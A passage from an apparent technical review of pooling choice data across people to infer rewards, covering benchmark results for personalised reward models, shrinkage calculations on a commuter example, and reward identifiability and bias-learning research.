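| Single pooled model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

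Complete pooling improved on the pretrained model by about five percentage points. The best personal method added another 0.5 to 1.2 points, and several personal methods did worse than the pooled model. Cai and colleagues' headline figures for their method are slightly higher, at 65.3% and 69.6% overall, but those results use a newer pretrained model than most of the other rows do.

Raising the number of comparisons per training user on Reddit TL;DR from 100 to 150 improved both the pooled model and Meta Reward Modeling by 0.3 points. The extra labels therefore seem to have helped mostly by improving what the models learned about preferences users have in common. Using more than two components made no noticeable difference.

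None of these studies reports a complete reward model fitted to one real person's data alone. Cai and colleagues come closest with a version of their method that trains each user's loadings independently. That version reached 63.1% in a test whose other figures match those for PRISM. Independent loadings were about a point worse than complete pooling, and Meta Reward Modeling was slightly better than both. One would expect this order when people differ, but by less than the error in an estimate from a few conversations.

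Eldagla and colleagues looked for user effects more directly. On Community Alignment, the pretrained model was right 64.0% of the time and LoRe was 3.2 points worse. LoRe had memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of training comparisons but only 61% of new ones. Their own method was 3.0 points better than the pretrained model, but setting all its user effects to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from the population effect.

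The penalty doesn't seem to be responsible. Values from 0 to 16 gave the same result, so the user effects contributed nothing even when they could be large. They also contributed nothing for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

The researchers also fitted the shared parts to 140 people, froze them, and estimated only the user effects of 60 others:

| Comparisons from the new user | Population effect only | With the user effect | Difference in percentage points |
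|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

With five or ten comparisons, the user effects mostly fitted noise. More data made them less harmful, but they never helped. Ignoring the new users' comparisons and giving everyone the population's reward would have worked better.

Xu and colleagues report larger gains. With 100 comparisons per training user and 50 per new user on Reddit TL;DR, PerSPL reached 70.7% for training users and 70.1% for new ones, compared with 63.2% and 64.3% for a single pooled model. But the pooled model did worse than the pretrained model it was built on, which scored about 64.5%. It also did much worse than Cai and colleagues' pooled model, which reached 67.8% with the same numbers of users and comparisons and an older pretrained model. Much of the apparent gain therefore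 probably comes from a weak baseline. PerSPL beat Meta Reward Modeling by only 0.7 points for training users and 0.3 for new ones.

The unlabelled answers also account for only a small part of PerSPL's advantage over LoRe, which has the same structure. Without those answers or centring, PerSPL reached 69.5% accuracy for training users, compared with 65.3% for LoRe. Other differences in how the researchers trained the two models must therefore account for 4.2 of the 5.4 points between them. When the researchers added the unlabelled answers without centring, errors in the model's guesses reduced its accuracy to 63.7%.

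On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL reached 83.0% for training users and 81.0% for new ones, 2.7 and 2.9 points above the pooled model. This is the most encouraging result for real people because each new user supplied just 12 comparisons. VPL and PAL scored only 58% to 65%, but this is not a fair test of their designs because Xu and colleagues ran them on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, much smaller and older language models.

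### Results for simulated users

A simulated user is a formula for choosing between answers. In PersonalLLM, each user's reward is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models. Xu and colleagues gave each of their HelpSteer2 users weights over five qualities that human raters had scored: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The users in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 choose answers based on different qualities.

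Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested a method called preference-aligned test-time training on three of these benchmarks. For each of a user's past comparisons, the method takes the difference between the language model's internal features for the preferred and the rejected answers, and uses it to adjust some of the model's weights. Answers similar to those the user preferred before then score higher. Every user starts from the same weights, and the adjustments need no further training.

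The next table compares each study's main method with its own pooled model. The figures are for new users where a study reported them separately. The test-time training figures are for the larger of the two language models Wang and colleagues used.

| Data | Users | Personal method | Pooled model | Personal model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | Meta Reward Modeling | 64.2% | 64.9% | +0.7 |
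| Reddit TL;DR | Real | Meta Reward Modeling | 67.8% | 69.0% | +1.2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | PerSPL | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | PerSPL | 78.1% | 81.0% | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment | Real | Population and user effects | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | PerSPL | 89.0% | 95.5% | +6.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | PerSPL | 63.2% | 71.2% | +8.0 |
| UF-P-2 | Simulated | Test-time training | 49.9% | 74.5% | +24.6 |
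| UF-P-4 | Simulated | Test-time training | 58.5% | 64.6% | +6.1 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | Test-time training | 50.0% | 62.5% | +12.5 |

Simulated users are easier to tell apart, partly because their rewards often have the form that the methods assume. A PersonalLLM user is a weighted average of ten shared reward functions, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, the same form LoRe assumes. HelpSteer2 users differ along five axes, and Xu and colleagues gave PerSPL five components for that data set. Unlike real people, simulated users are also perfectly consistent unless the researchers add noise.

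The size of the gain also depends on how much researchers make their users disagree. On UF-P-2, a pooled model did no better than a coin toss, which leaves a personal model a lot of room to improve on it. The pooled models in the two PersonalLLM rows were right 89% and 50% of the time, although both studies built their users from the same benchmark. The studies used different language models and may also have selected users and comparisons differently.

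More labels from each user did not always help much, even in simulation. On a more varied version of HelpSteer2, PerSPL's accuracy for new users rose from 65.5% with 10 comparisons per user to 66.0% with 50. In Xu and colleagues' results, Meta Reward Modeling did not improve.

Wang and colleagues also found a problem with the simplest way to personalise a reward model, which is to include the user's past comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels in every past comparison, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes, but 86% of the model's correct predictions stayed the same. On UF-P-2, adding past comparisons to the prompt raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to above 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons stayed below 54%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked,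 rather than on which responses the user preferred. With test-time training, 78% of the correct predictions changed when the labels were swapped.

A personal reward model can therefore beat a pooled one without having learned what the user prefers. Reversing the labels is an easy way to check for this, and it would be useful to try it on real people's data too.

### Can the tests detect a small gain?

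Real gains are small enough that test-set size matters. Chatbot Arena's 38 users have 571 test comparisons in total, of which roughly 285 are for new users. A gain of 2.9 points for new users means predicting about eight more comparisons correctly. If the pooled and personal models disagree on one comparison in ten, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gain could easily be partly luck.

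Xu and colleagues report confidence intervals for PerSPL's lead over the strongest other method, and most exclude zero. But they calculated the intervals by resampling the results of five training runs, and every run used the same 571 test comparisons. The intervals therefore show that the lead doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not that it would hold for 38 other people.

The tests are even less informative about individuals. With 15 test comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error of one person's measured accuracy is 12 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether personalisation helped that person.

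This also makes it hard to identify the users whom a model serves badly. Cai and colleagues report that Meta Reward Modeling averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, for the tenth of PRISM training users with the lowest accuracy, and that the other methods did worse. Most of the apparent gap between these users and everyone else could be noise. The median user in Eldagla and colleagues' version of PRISM has 15 test comparisons. If every user had that many and a true accuracy of 65%, the worst tenth would average about 43% by chance.

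Mistakes in preparing the data can affect measured accuracy much more than personalisation does. LoRe's released code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list, which added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers. A model could therefore predict the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Eldagla and colleagues found that correcting this reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, they also report that the fault explains the method's higher published accuracies. LoRe's 63% on PRISM in Cai and colleagues' experiment does not appear to be inflated in this way.

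Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what users would notice. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only how well their personal reward models predict choices, and did not use them to train a language model or ask users whether they preferred its answers.

### Do user profiles help?

If users give too few labels, a reward model might learn about them from other records, such as their past questions. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The reward model had to pick the answer that met the criteria.

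Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time in each of three subject areas when its prompt included the criteria. Without the criteria or any information about the user, it was still the most accurate model tested, at 72.4% to 75.9%. Ma and colleagues conclude that about 20 percentage points of accuracy depend on preferences specific to the user.

A model that knows nothing about the user can do this well because many personal criteria overlap with what most people want. It may also be detecting differences in general quality or style. The researchers describe the two answers as equal in general quality, but their human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time.

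Ma and colleagues then trained five kinds of reward model on two language models, with and without a written summary of the user's history. On the larger language model, the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 7.4 points. On the smaller one, it raised accuracy in only 5 of 15 and lowered PAL's by 5 to 7 points. The most accurate combination in all three subject areas was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the smaller language model, without the summary. (The paper's appendix suggests that this model still received some information about the user, so it isn't a pure case of complete pooling.)

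Pasting raw profiles into the prompts of ready-made reward models usually made the models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. Past questions therefore contain useful information, but reward models don't reliably extract it on their own.

This benchmark provides little evidence about learning from choices. It has one question per user, so no method could use that user's earlier comparisons, and the researchers had to adapt VPL, PAL and the others to work without them. They also trained these models on data from Chatbot Arena users and tested them on questions from a different source.

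### What do users share, and what do they dispute?

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to describe the population effect in words. They asked a language model to write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or fluency, and used the average difference in features as the direction of that quality. They compared these directions with a population effect fitted to the 941 most active English-language participants in Community Alignment.

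The shared reward was higher for answers that were confident, helpful, fluent, varied, well formatted and factual, and lower for repetitive ones. Of eleven qualities, these seven matched the shared reward better than random directions did. Length hardly mattered, since the answer with more words won only 50.8% of comparisons.

This description is very incomplete. The strongest match, confidence, had a cosine of 0.08, where 1 means identical directions. The result also depends on which language model writes the examples. When a different one wrote them, variety no longer stood out from random directions. For repetition, the two language models' examples gave directions that pointed somewhat away from each other, with a cosine of −0.25.

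The shared direction is also less definite than it looks. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the participants gave directions with a cosine of only 0.37, but the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that other half. Quite different weights can therefore make almost the same predictions, which is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting any one set of weights.

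The shared reward is also not a universal human preference. On Community Alignment, the direction learned from PRISM was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. People within each data set share some preferences, but the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from differences between the people.

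The study found no specific disagreement among users. Each person's fitted direction was almost the same as the shared one, and a randomly chosen other person's direction predicted their choices about as well as their own. Users may still disagree, because the shared reward gets roughly a third of choices wrong. Some of those errors may come from people choosing inconsistently, and some from lasting differences that the method missed.

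The study would probably have found strong differences between users if they had existed. In one check, the researchers planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users, with only 15 comparisons per person, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In another, they simulated 60 users with conflicting preferences. A single shared direction was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time.

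However, both checks used tastes that the features could express. Those features come from a reward model trained to score a response the same way for every user, so they may leave out qualities on which people disagree. Tastes for those qualities would not show up in this study, however many comparisons each person made.

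## Which errors does pooling add, and which does it leave?

Studies of personal reward models mostly report accuracy averaged over users, which can improve even while the model gets worse for some of them. Partial pooling makes the model worse for agents far from the population mean. Pooling can also mislead an analyst about agents who choose carelessly, or whose circumstances depend on their tastes. Adding more similar agents doesn't remove two other sources of error. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and all the agents can make the same mistake.

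### Unusual agents

In the earlier population of commuters, weights have mean m = 1 and variance τ² = 0.25. Suppose one commuter has w = −0.5. She prefers the bus and takes the train on only 38% of mornings. For a ten-morning record, her sampling variance v is 0.43, so the shrinkage formula gives her own data a share of 0.37. Her expected estimate is

0.37 × (−0.5) + 0.63 × 1 = 0.45

The analyst will therefore usually conclude that she prefers the train. The pooled estimate of her preference has an expected squared error of 0.95, of which 0.89 comes from the pull towards the mean and 0.06 from chance. An estimate based on her ten mornings alone would have an expected squared error of 0.43.

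An exact calculation also rarely gives her a negative weight. Her most probable weight is negative only if k − n/2 + m/τ² < 0, where k is the number of mornings out of n that she takes the train. Here that means k − 5 + 4 < 0, so she would have to take the bus on all ten mornings, and the chance of that is less than 1%. By the shrinkage formula, she needs about 35 recorded mornings before her expected estimate turns negative.

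Comparing the two squared errors shows who loses from partial pooling. It is worse than separate estimation for any agent with

(w − m)² > 2τ² + v

With ten mornings and v = 0.51, this means commuters whose weights are more than about 1 from the mean, or roughly 4% of a normal population. The average squared error across all commuters still falls from 0.51 to 0.17. But pooling would hurt the same people again if the analyst recorded another ten mornings, because their errors come from their unusual tastes, not from chance.

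### A small group beside a large one

The pull can shift estimates for a whole group in the same direction. Suppose 90% of commuters belong to a group with mean weight 1 and 10% to a group with mean weight −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. An analyst who ignores the groups and fits one normal distribution will find a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.61. After ten mornings, the expected estimate is 0.91 for a typical member of the large group and −0.18 for a typical member of the small group.

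The error is nine times as large for the small group (0.82 against 0.09), because its members are nine times as far from the overall mean. If the group made up 1% of the population, its typical member would get an estimate of +0.26, which has the wrong sign. Adding more commuters in the same proportions would make the estimates of the mean and variance more precise, but would not reduce the pull toward the overall mean.

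The simplest remedy is to give each group its own mean, so that the estimates for the small group move towards −1. The analyst then has to know who belongs to which group, which may require collecting sensitive information. A small group's mean is also hard to estimate. With five members and ten mornings each, its standard error is 0.39. The new model also pulls the estimates for unusual members towards their group's mean, just as the old one pulled the small group's estimates towards the shared mean. A member who likes the train as much as the majority does, with w = 1, would now get an expected estimate of −0.34.

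An analyst who can't name the groups can use a population distribution with heavier tails. Suppose 95% of weights come from the original distribution and 5% from one with the same mean but a variance of 4. If v is 0.51 for everyone, a commuter whose own estimate is −2 now gets a pooled estimate of −1.24 instead of 0.01, because such an extreme estimate probably belongs to someone very unusual. But a commuter whose own estimate is −0.5 gets 0.45 instead of 0.51, so heavier tails hardly help someone who is only moderately unusual. They also leave larger errors for ordinary commuters whose records happen to be very misleading. And the analyst needs data from many agents to learn how heavy the tails are.

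In the early 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a more direct limit. The analyst shrinks each estimate as usual, but never moves it further than a fixed distance from the agent's own estimate. If errors are normal and the cap is c, no agent's expected squared error can exceed v + c². For the commuter with w = −0.5, a cap of 0.5 has these effects:

| Method | Her expected estimate | Her squared error | Average squared error in the population |
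|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimation | −0.50 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Partial pooling | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Partial pooling, moved by at most 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The cap removes most of the extra error for her and keeps about four-fifths of the average gain. It seems worthwhile when a large error about one person does more harm than small errors about many, and the analyst can use it without knowing any groups.

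### Careless agents and careful ones

Choices depend only on the product of an agent's consistency μ and its weight w, so a careless agent looks like an indifferent one. A commuter with w = −1 and μ = 0.2 takes the train on 45% of mornings. An analyst who assumes μ = 1 for everyone will infer that the commuter has almost no preference. With m = 1 and τ² = 0.25, partial pooling will then move the expected estimate of the commuter's w to about 0.54.

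Under complete pooling, more consistent agents have more influence on the estimate. Suppose half of the commuters have preference weight w = 1 and consistency μ = 3, and the other half have w = −1 and μ = 0.5. Their preferences are equally strong and opposite, but the first group takes the train on 95% of mornings and the second on 38%. The pooled weight is 0.69, in favour of the train. It would be zero if everyone had the same consistency.

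When the data cover several features, ratios of weights avoid the problem. A commuter who gives 0.1 to each minute saved and −0.5 to each dollar spent will pay 20 cents to save a minute. If she became half as consistent, both estimated weights would halve, but their ratio would stay the same. Analysts can therefore compare how different people trade money for time without knowing how consistent each person is. However, the ratio does not measure how much each person would gain from a faster train, which an average over people requires.

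Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first model estimates a separate consistency c for each agent. It makes each agent's rewards add up to one, but this does not fully fix their scale, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. If a commuter takes the train 73% of the time, the rewards could be 1 for the train and 0 for the bus with c = 1, or 0.55 and 0.45 with c = 10. Both explanations fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on the assumed population distributions of c and of the rewards, which would be guesses for real people.

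### Circumstances that agents choose

An analyst can't learn anything about the value of time from one commuter whose route never changes, so the analyst compares commuters whose trains save them different amounts of time. That comparison is fair only if the commuters are otherwise alike, and they may not be, because people choose where to live partly based on their preferences.

Suppose all commuters value each minute saved at 0.1. Half of them like trains for their own sake, which adds 1 to the train's reward. They have moved to a district where the train saves 20 minutes. The other half dislike trains, which subtracts 1, and live where the train is no faster than the bus. The train's advantage is 3 in the first district and −1 in the second. An analyst who assumes that liking for trains is unrelated to district will attribute the whole difference of 4 to the 20 minutes saved and estimate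 the value of a minute at 0.2, twice the true figure.

If the operator then made the slow district's train 10 minutes faster, the analyst would predict that 73% of the district's commuters would take it, when only 50% would. Partial pooling makes the same error if it assumes the same population distribution for both districts, as in Greene's simulations. Data from more commuters would make the wrong value look more certain without correcting it.

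The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and take a difference in circumstances for a difference in taste. Suppose half of the commuters have a 15-minute walk to the station that nobody recorded. At 0.1 per minute, the walk lowers the train's reward by 1.5, so the analyst will conclude that these people like trains less. The apparent variance of tastes rises from 0.25 to 0.81. Partial pooling then gives too much weight to each person's ten mornings, and it will mispredict what someone does after moving next to the station.

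A mistake about which options an agent had can reverse the inferred preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who was effectively unable to judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's feedback is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot learns the opposite reward.

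For example, suppose a commuter wants a fast journey and takes a 40-minute tram because her only other option is a 50-minute bus. The analyst wrongly believes that her options were the tram, a 30-minute train and a 20-minute express. She picked the slowest of these, so she appears to dislike speed. If nobody in her suburb can take those trains, pooling their records will repeat the error for all of them.

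Analysts can reduce these problems by comparing each person's choices before and after a change that the person didn't choose, such as a new timetable. Conditional logit uses only such within-person comparisons, so it discards the differences between people, which often contain most of the information that pooling was meant to provide.

### Several rewards for one behaviour

When actions have later consequences, even unlimited data about an agent's behaviour leave its reward open. Suppose that every month a person lives in either a city or a village and can stay or move. She discounts the future by 0.9 per month. Take whatever reward explains her behaviour and change it as follows:

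- Moving to the village costs an extra 9.
- Each month of staying in the village earns an extra 1.
- Moving back to the city earns an extra 10.

These changes cancel out, so she would behave the same way under both rewards. If she is in the village, staying for good earns an extra 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and leaving at once also earns an extra 10. If she is in the city, moving to the village lowers her reward by 9 now, but being there next month is worth an extra 10, which is worth 9 today.

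Any other number could replace the 10 if the other two changed in proportion. More generally, the analyst can choose any long-run value for each state, as in the conversion from log odds to rewards, so an environment with S states leaves S numbers undetermined. One of them is a constant added to all rewards, which doesn't matter, but the others can matter a great deal when the environment changes.

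A thousand more people in the same two places would not help if they discounted the future in the same way, because the changes would cancel out for all of them. One person with a discount factor of 0.5 would be more useful, because in the village the changed reward would give her an extra 2 for staying for good and an extra 10 for leaving at once. She would leave more often under the changed reward than under the original, so we can tell from her behaviour which reward is right, provided she has the same reward as the first person.

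### What a second environment adds

Rolland and colleagues' condition generalises this test to any two agents with the same reward. For each action a, let T¹ₐ be the table of transition probabilities in the first agent's environment and T²ₐ the one in the second's. The discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analyst places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, does the same for every other action, and stacks the results into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

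rank of the matrix = 2S − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations in the matrix. There are 2S unknowns, one long-run value per state for each agent. Each state-action pair gives one equation, because the same reward must explain both agents' actions. The constant can never be determined, so there are at most 2S − 1 independent equations.

The example has two states, and the condition requires a rank of 3. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the rank is 3. If both factors are 0.9, the rank is 2, and the village's extra value remains unknown.

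When only the discount factors differ, the condition simplifies to requiring that different actions lead to sufficiently different states, as staying and moving do. If both actions led to the same place, we could learn nothing about the value of being there from differences in patience.

The condition seems easy to meet in environments without special structure. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid with 100 cells, a difference in how often the two agents' moves went astray was enough to meet the condition. But the analyst must know the transition probabilities accurately, because small errors in them can make a matrix whose rank is too low appear to pass. The paper's safety margin, for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, requires the matrix's distance from losing rank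 to exceed about 2.5 times the error in the transition tables.

Pooling data across agents can't show how much they value conditions they don't affect. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every option on rainy days would not change any commuter's choices, because nobody's choice affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state changes independently of what agents do, the reward can't be identified from any number of agents, even if that part behaves differently in each environment. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of how people travel in the rain, but it does affect predictions of whether they would pay to live somewhere drier.

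The analyst may still be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agents around, the reward stayed ambiguous, but four agents under different winds were enough to predict the best behaviour under others, and a fifth added nothing. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two agents gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but this was still enough to predict what the firm would do in a third environment. The researchers could identify the reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. That result came from the assumption rather than from adding agents, and it is only as reliable as the choice of those three features.

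All of these results require the agents to share one reward. If people with different discount factors also want different things from village life, the analyst can't tell whether an impatient person leaves because of her impatience or because she dislikes the village. People's choice of circumstances causes trouble here too, because those who want different things tend to live in different environments.

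### One person, many tasks

Following the same person through several tasks avoids assuming that different people agree. If the learner can design the tasks, Amin and colleagues' binary search for the fixed, personal part of the reward can test every state in each task. Ten tasks then narrow the range of possible values in every state from 2 to about 0.002.

When someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, because the same uninformative task could come up forever. Amin and colleagues therefore count the learner's mistakes instead. For each task, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of reward weights that might be right and proposes the best policy for the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out the half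 of the ellipsoid in which the proposal would have been at least as good as the demonstration. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

With ten weights, every correction shrinks the volume by at least 4%. For d weights, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε). An ambiguity that never leads to a significant mistake can stay unresolved, which is probably the right standard for an assistant. But the guarantee requires that the person demonstrate optimal behaviour and have one fixed personal reward. Corrections from two people who disagree could rule out the true weights of both.

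In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) object that assuming a known task reward is unrealistic in most applications. In their model, all agents share an unknown task reward, and each adds a preference for a certain strategy. Table tennis players all want to win the point, for example, but play in different styles. The method fits one reward per strategy and penalises each one's distance from the shared task reward.

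The researchers argue that varied demonstrations make the shared part less ambiguous, provided that everyone puts the task ahead of their style. They report that the learned task reward correlated highly with the true one in simulation. The argument is plausible for differences between players, because a style that only some of them have can't easily be mistaken for the goal. But if every player learned from a coach who discouraged backhands, that common habit could be mistaken for part of the goal, and the shared reward would penalize backhands.

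### Mistakes that everyone makes

Suppose commuters have w = 1, and a cancelled evening train lowers their reward by 3. The operator cancels one evening train in ten, but after a bad winter all the commuters believe it cancels half. They therefore act on an advantage of 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and mostly take the bus. An analyst who knows the true rate and assumes that the commuters do too solves w − 0.1 × 3 = −0.5 and concludes w = −0.2.

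Averaging across commuters would largely cancel the errors if their beliefs were wrong in different directions, but it doesn't cancel a mistake they all share. With 10,000 recorded mornings, the analyst would report −0.2 with a standard error of about 0.02. Partial pooling doesn't help either, because it moves each estimate towards a population mean that is wrong by the same 1.2.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the difficulty is. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward can explain the agent's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The analyst therefore cannot infer what the agent wants from behaviour alone, even knowing exactly what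 it would do in every situation.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this favours the wrong explanations:

1. Every explanation reproduces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
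2. Some absurd explanations need only that description and a few more lines. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that it gets a reward for doing whatever it does.
3. A sensible explanation also has to state how biased the agent is in each situation, so it is probably longer.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is an informal argument about human psychology, which the paper labels a conjecture. A separate result does not depend on the third step. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, then a planner that does the opposite, paired with the negative of that reward, explains it too, and the description is hardly any longer. For example, someone who likes trains and chooses well behaves the same as someone who hates trains and always picks what she likes least.

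Their poker example is less far-fetched. Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

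Most people would settle the matter by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, on the assumption that she pursues her goals sensibly when she has the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people can work out what others want only with assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. Data from more agents can't supply them either, because an analyst can reverse everyone's rewards and planners at the same time and still fit all the data.

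### Can an analyst learn the mistakes?

A mistake that everyone shares can be easier for an analyst to learn than one that differs from person to person. Suppose the operator guarantees the evening train to a hundred commuters for a month, and they believe it. Cancellations no longer affect their choices, so the analyst can infer from those choices that w = 1. The earlier gap of 1.5 must then have come from a believed cancellation rate of 50%, and the analyst can make the same correction for the other commuters if they hold the same belief.

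Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea without telling their program which bias to look for. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. Reversing all rewards and the planner would still fit the agent's behavior, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows the agent's reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

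In the first version, a neural network learns the planner from tasks with known rewards. The program then searches for the rewards that would make this planner produce the behaviour observed in the other tasks. In the second version, the network starts by imitating a simulated optimal agent. The program then adjusts the planner and the unknown rewards together to fit the real agent.

The agents were simulated and moved around 14 × 14 grids that contained seven rewarding or harmful squares. One agent was optimal and five had a bias: two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The program received 8,000 policies from each agent, and the first version knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards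 and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned. The table averages their results over the six agents of each kind:

| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisy but unbiased agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, assuming it is near-optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
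| Learn the planner without either assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume an optimal agent, exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The program learned almost nothing useful without an assumption about the agent's competence (the 2.6% in the fifth row), which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With such an assumption, learning the planner gave the best overall averages.

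Those averages overstate the evidence that the program learned biases. For agents without noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming no bias. Most of the overall advantage came from not having to know in advance whether an agent was noisy. The clearest exceptions were the noisy versions of the two agents that overvalued immediate rewards. With some rewards known, the program earned about 99% for these when it learned the planner, compared with 74% to 77% when it assumed noise alone.

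The last row also shows that using a neural network reduced performance. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed an optimal agent beat both learned planners by about nine points whenever the agent was not noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical method needs a middle way between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. A better network might close some of the gap, but it would not make it easier to find 7,000 tasks in which somebody already knows what a person wants. The researchers also acknowledge that people may well have different biases in different kinds of task.

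Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) later tested, in *Human irrationality*, whether a partly correct model of an agent's bias helps in inferring its reward. They simulated agents with several known biases in small random environments, a grid world and a driving task. Treating a biased agent as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of its reward than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave better estimates than assuming noise.

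They also found that a bias can help an analyst who knows about it. In the random environments, every type of bias but one had some strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than a perfectly rational agent did. In their driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so her behavior reveals her preference.

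In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so that a better model guarantees a better estimate.

The commuter model shows why such conditions matter. Suppose a small bias makes a commuter take the train on 99% of mornings instead of 99.9%. An analyst who doesn't know about the bias will underestimate her weight by 2.3. For a commuter who takes the train about half the time, the same shift of 0.9 percentage points changes the estimate by only 0.04. A small shared bias therefore distorts estimates most for the agents with the clearest preferences, and adding more people with the same bias would not make those estimates more accurate.

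## How much should one pool, and how can one tell whether it helped?

With one weight and known variances, the share b = τ² / (τ² + v) determines how much to pool. But someone with a real data set knows neither variance, usually has many weights to estimate, and can't be sure the agents form a single population. They have to estimate the pooling strength from the data and then test the result on choices left out of the fit.

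### What each record contains

The average number of observations per agent can be misleading. If 900 commuters have two recorded mornings each and 100 have 82 each, the average is ten, but under complete pooling 82% of the data would come from a tenth of the commuters. The analyst should look at the whole distribution and compare it with the number of weights, d.

Coverage needs a separate check of whether each feature varies within an agent's own choices, only between agents, or not at all. Pooling cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never varies. If a feature varies only between agents, its estimated weight depends on the assumption that tastes are unrelated to circumstances. That assumption failed for the commuters who had moved to the district with fast trains.

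### How much the agents differ

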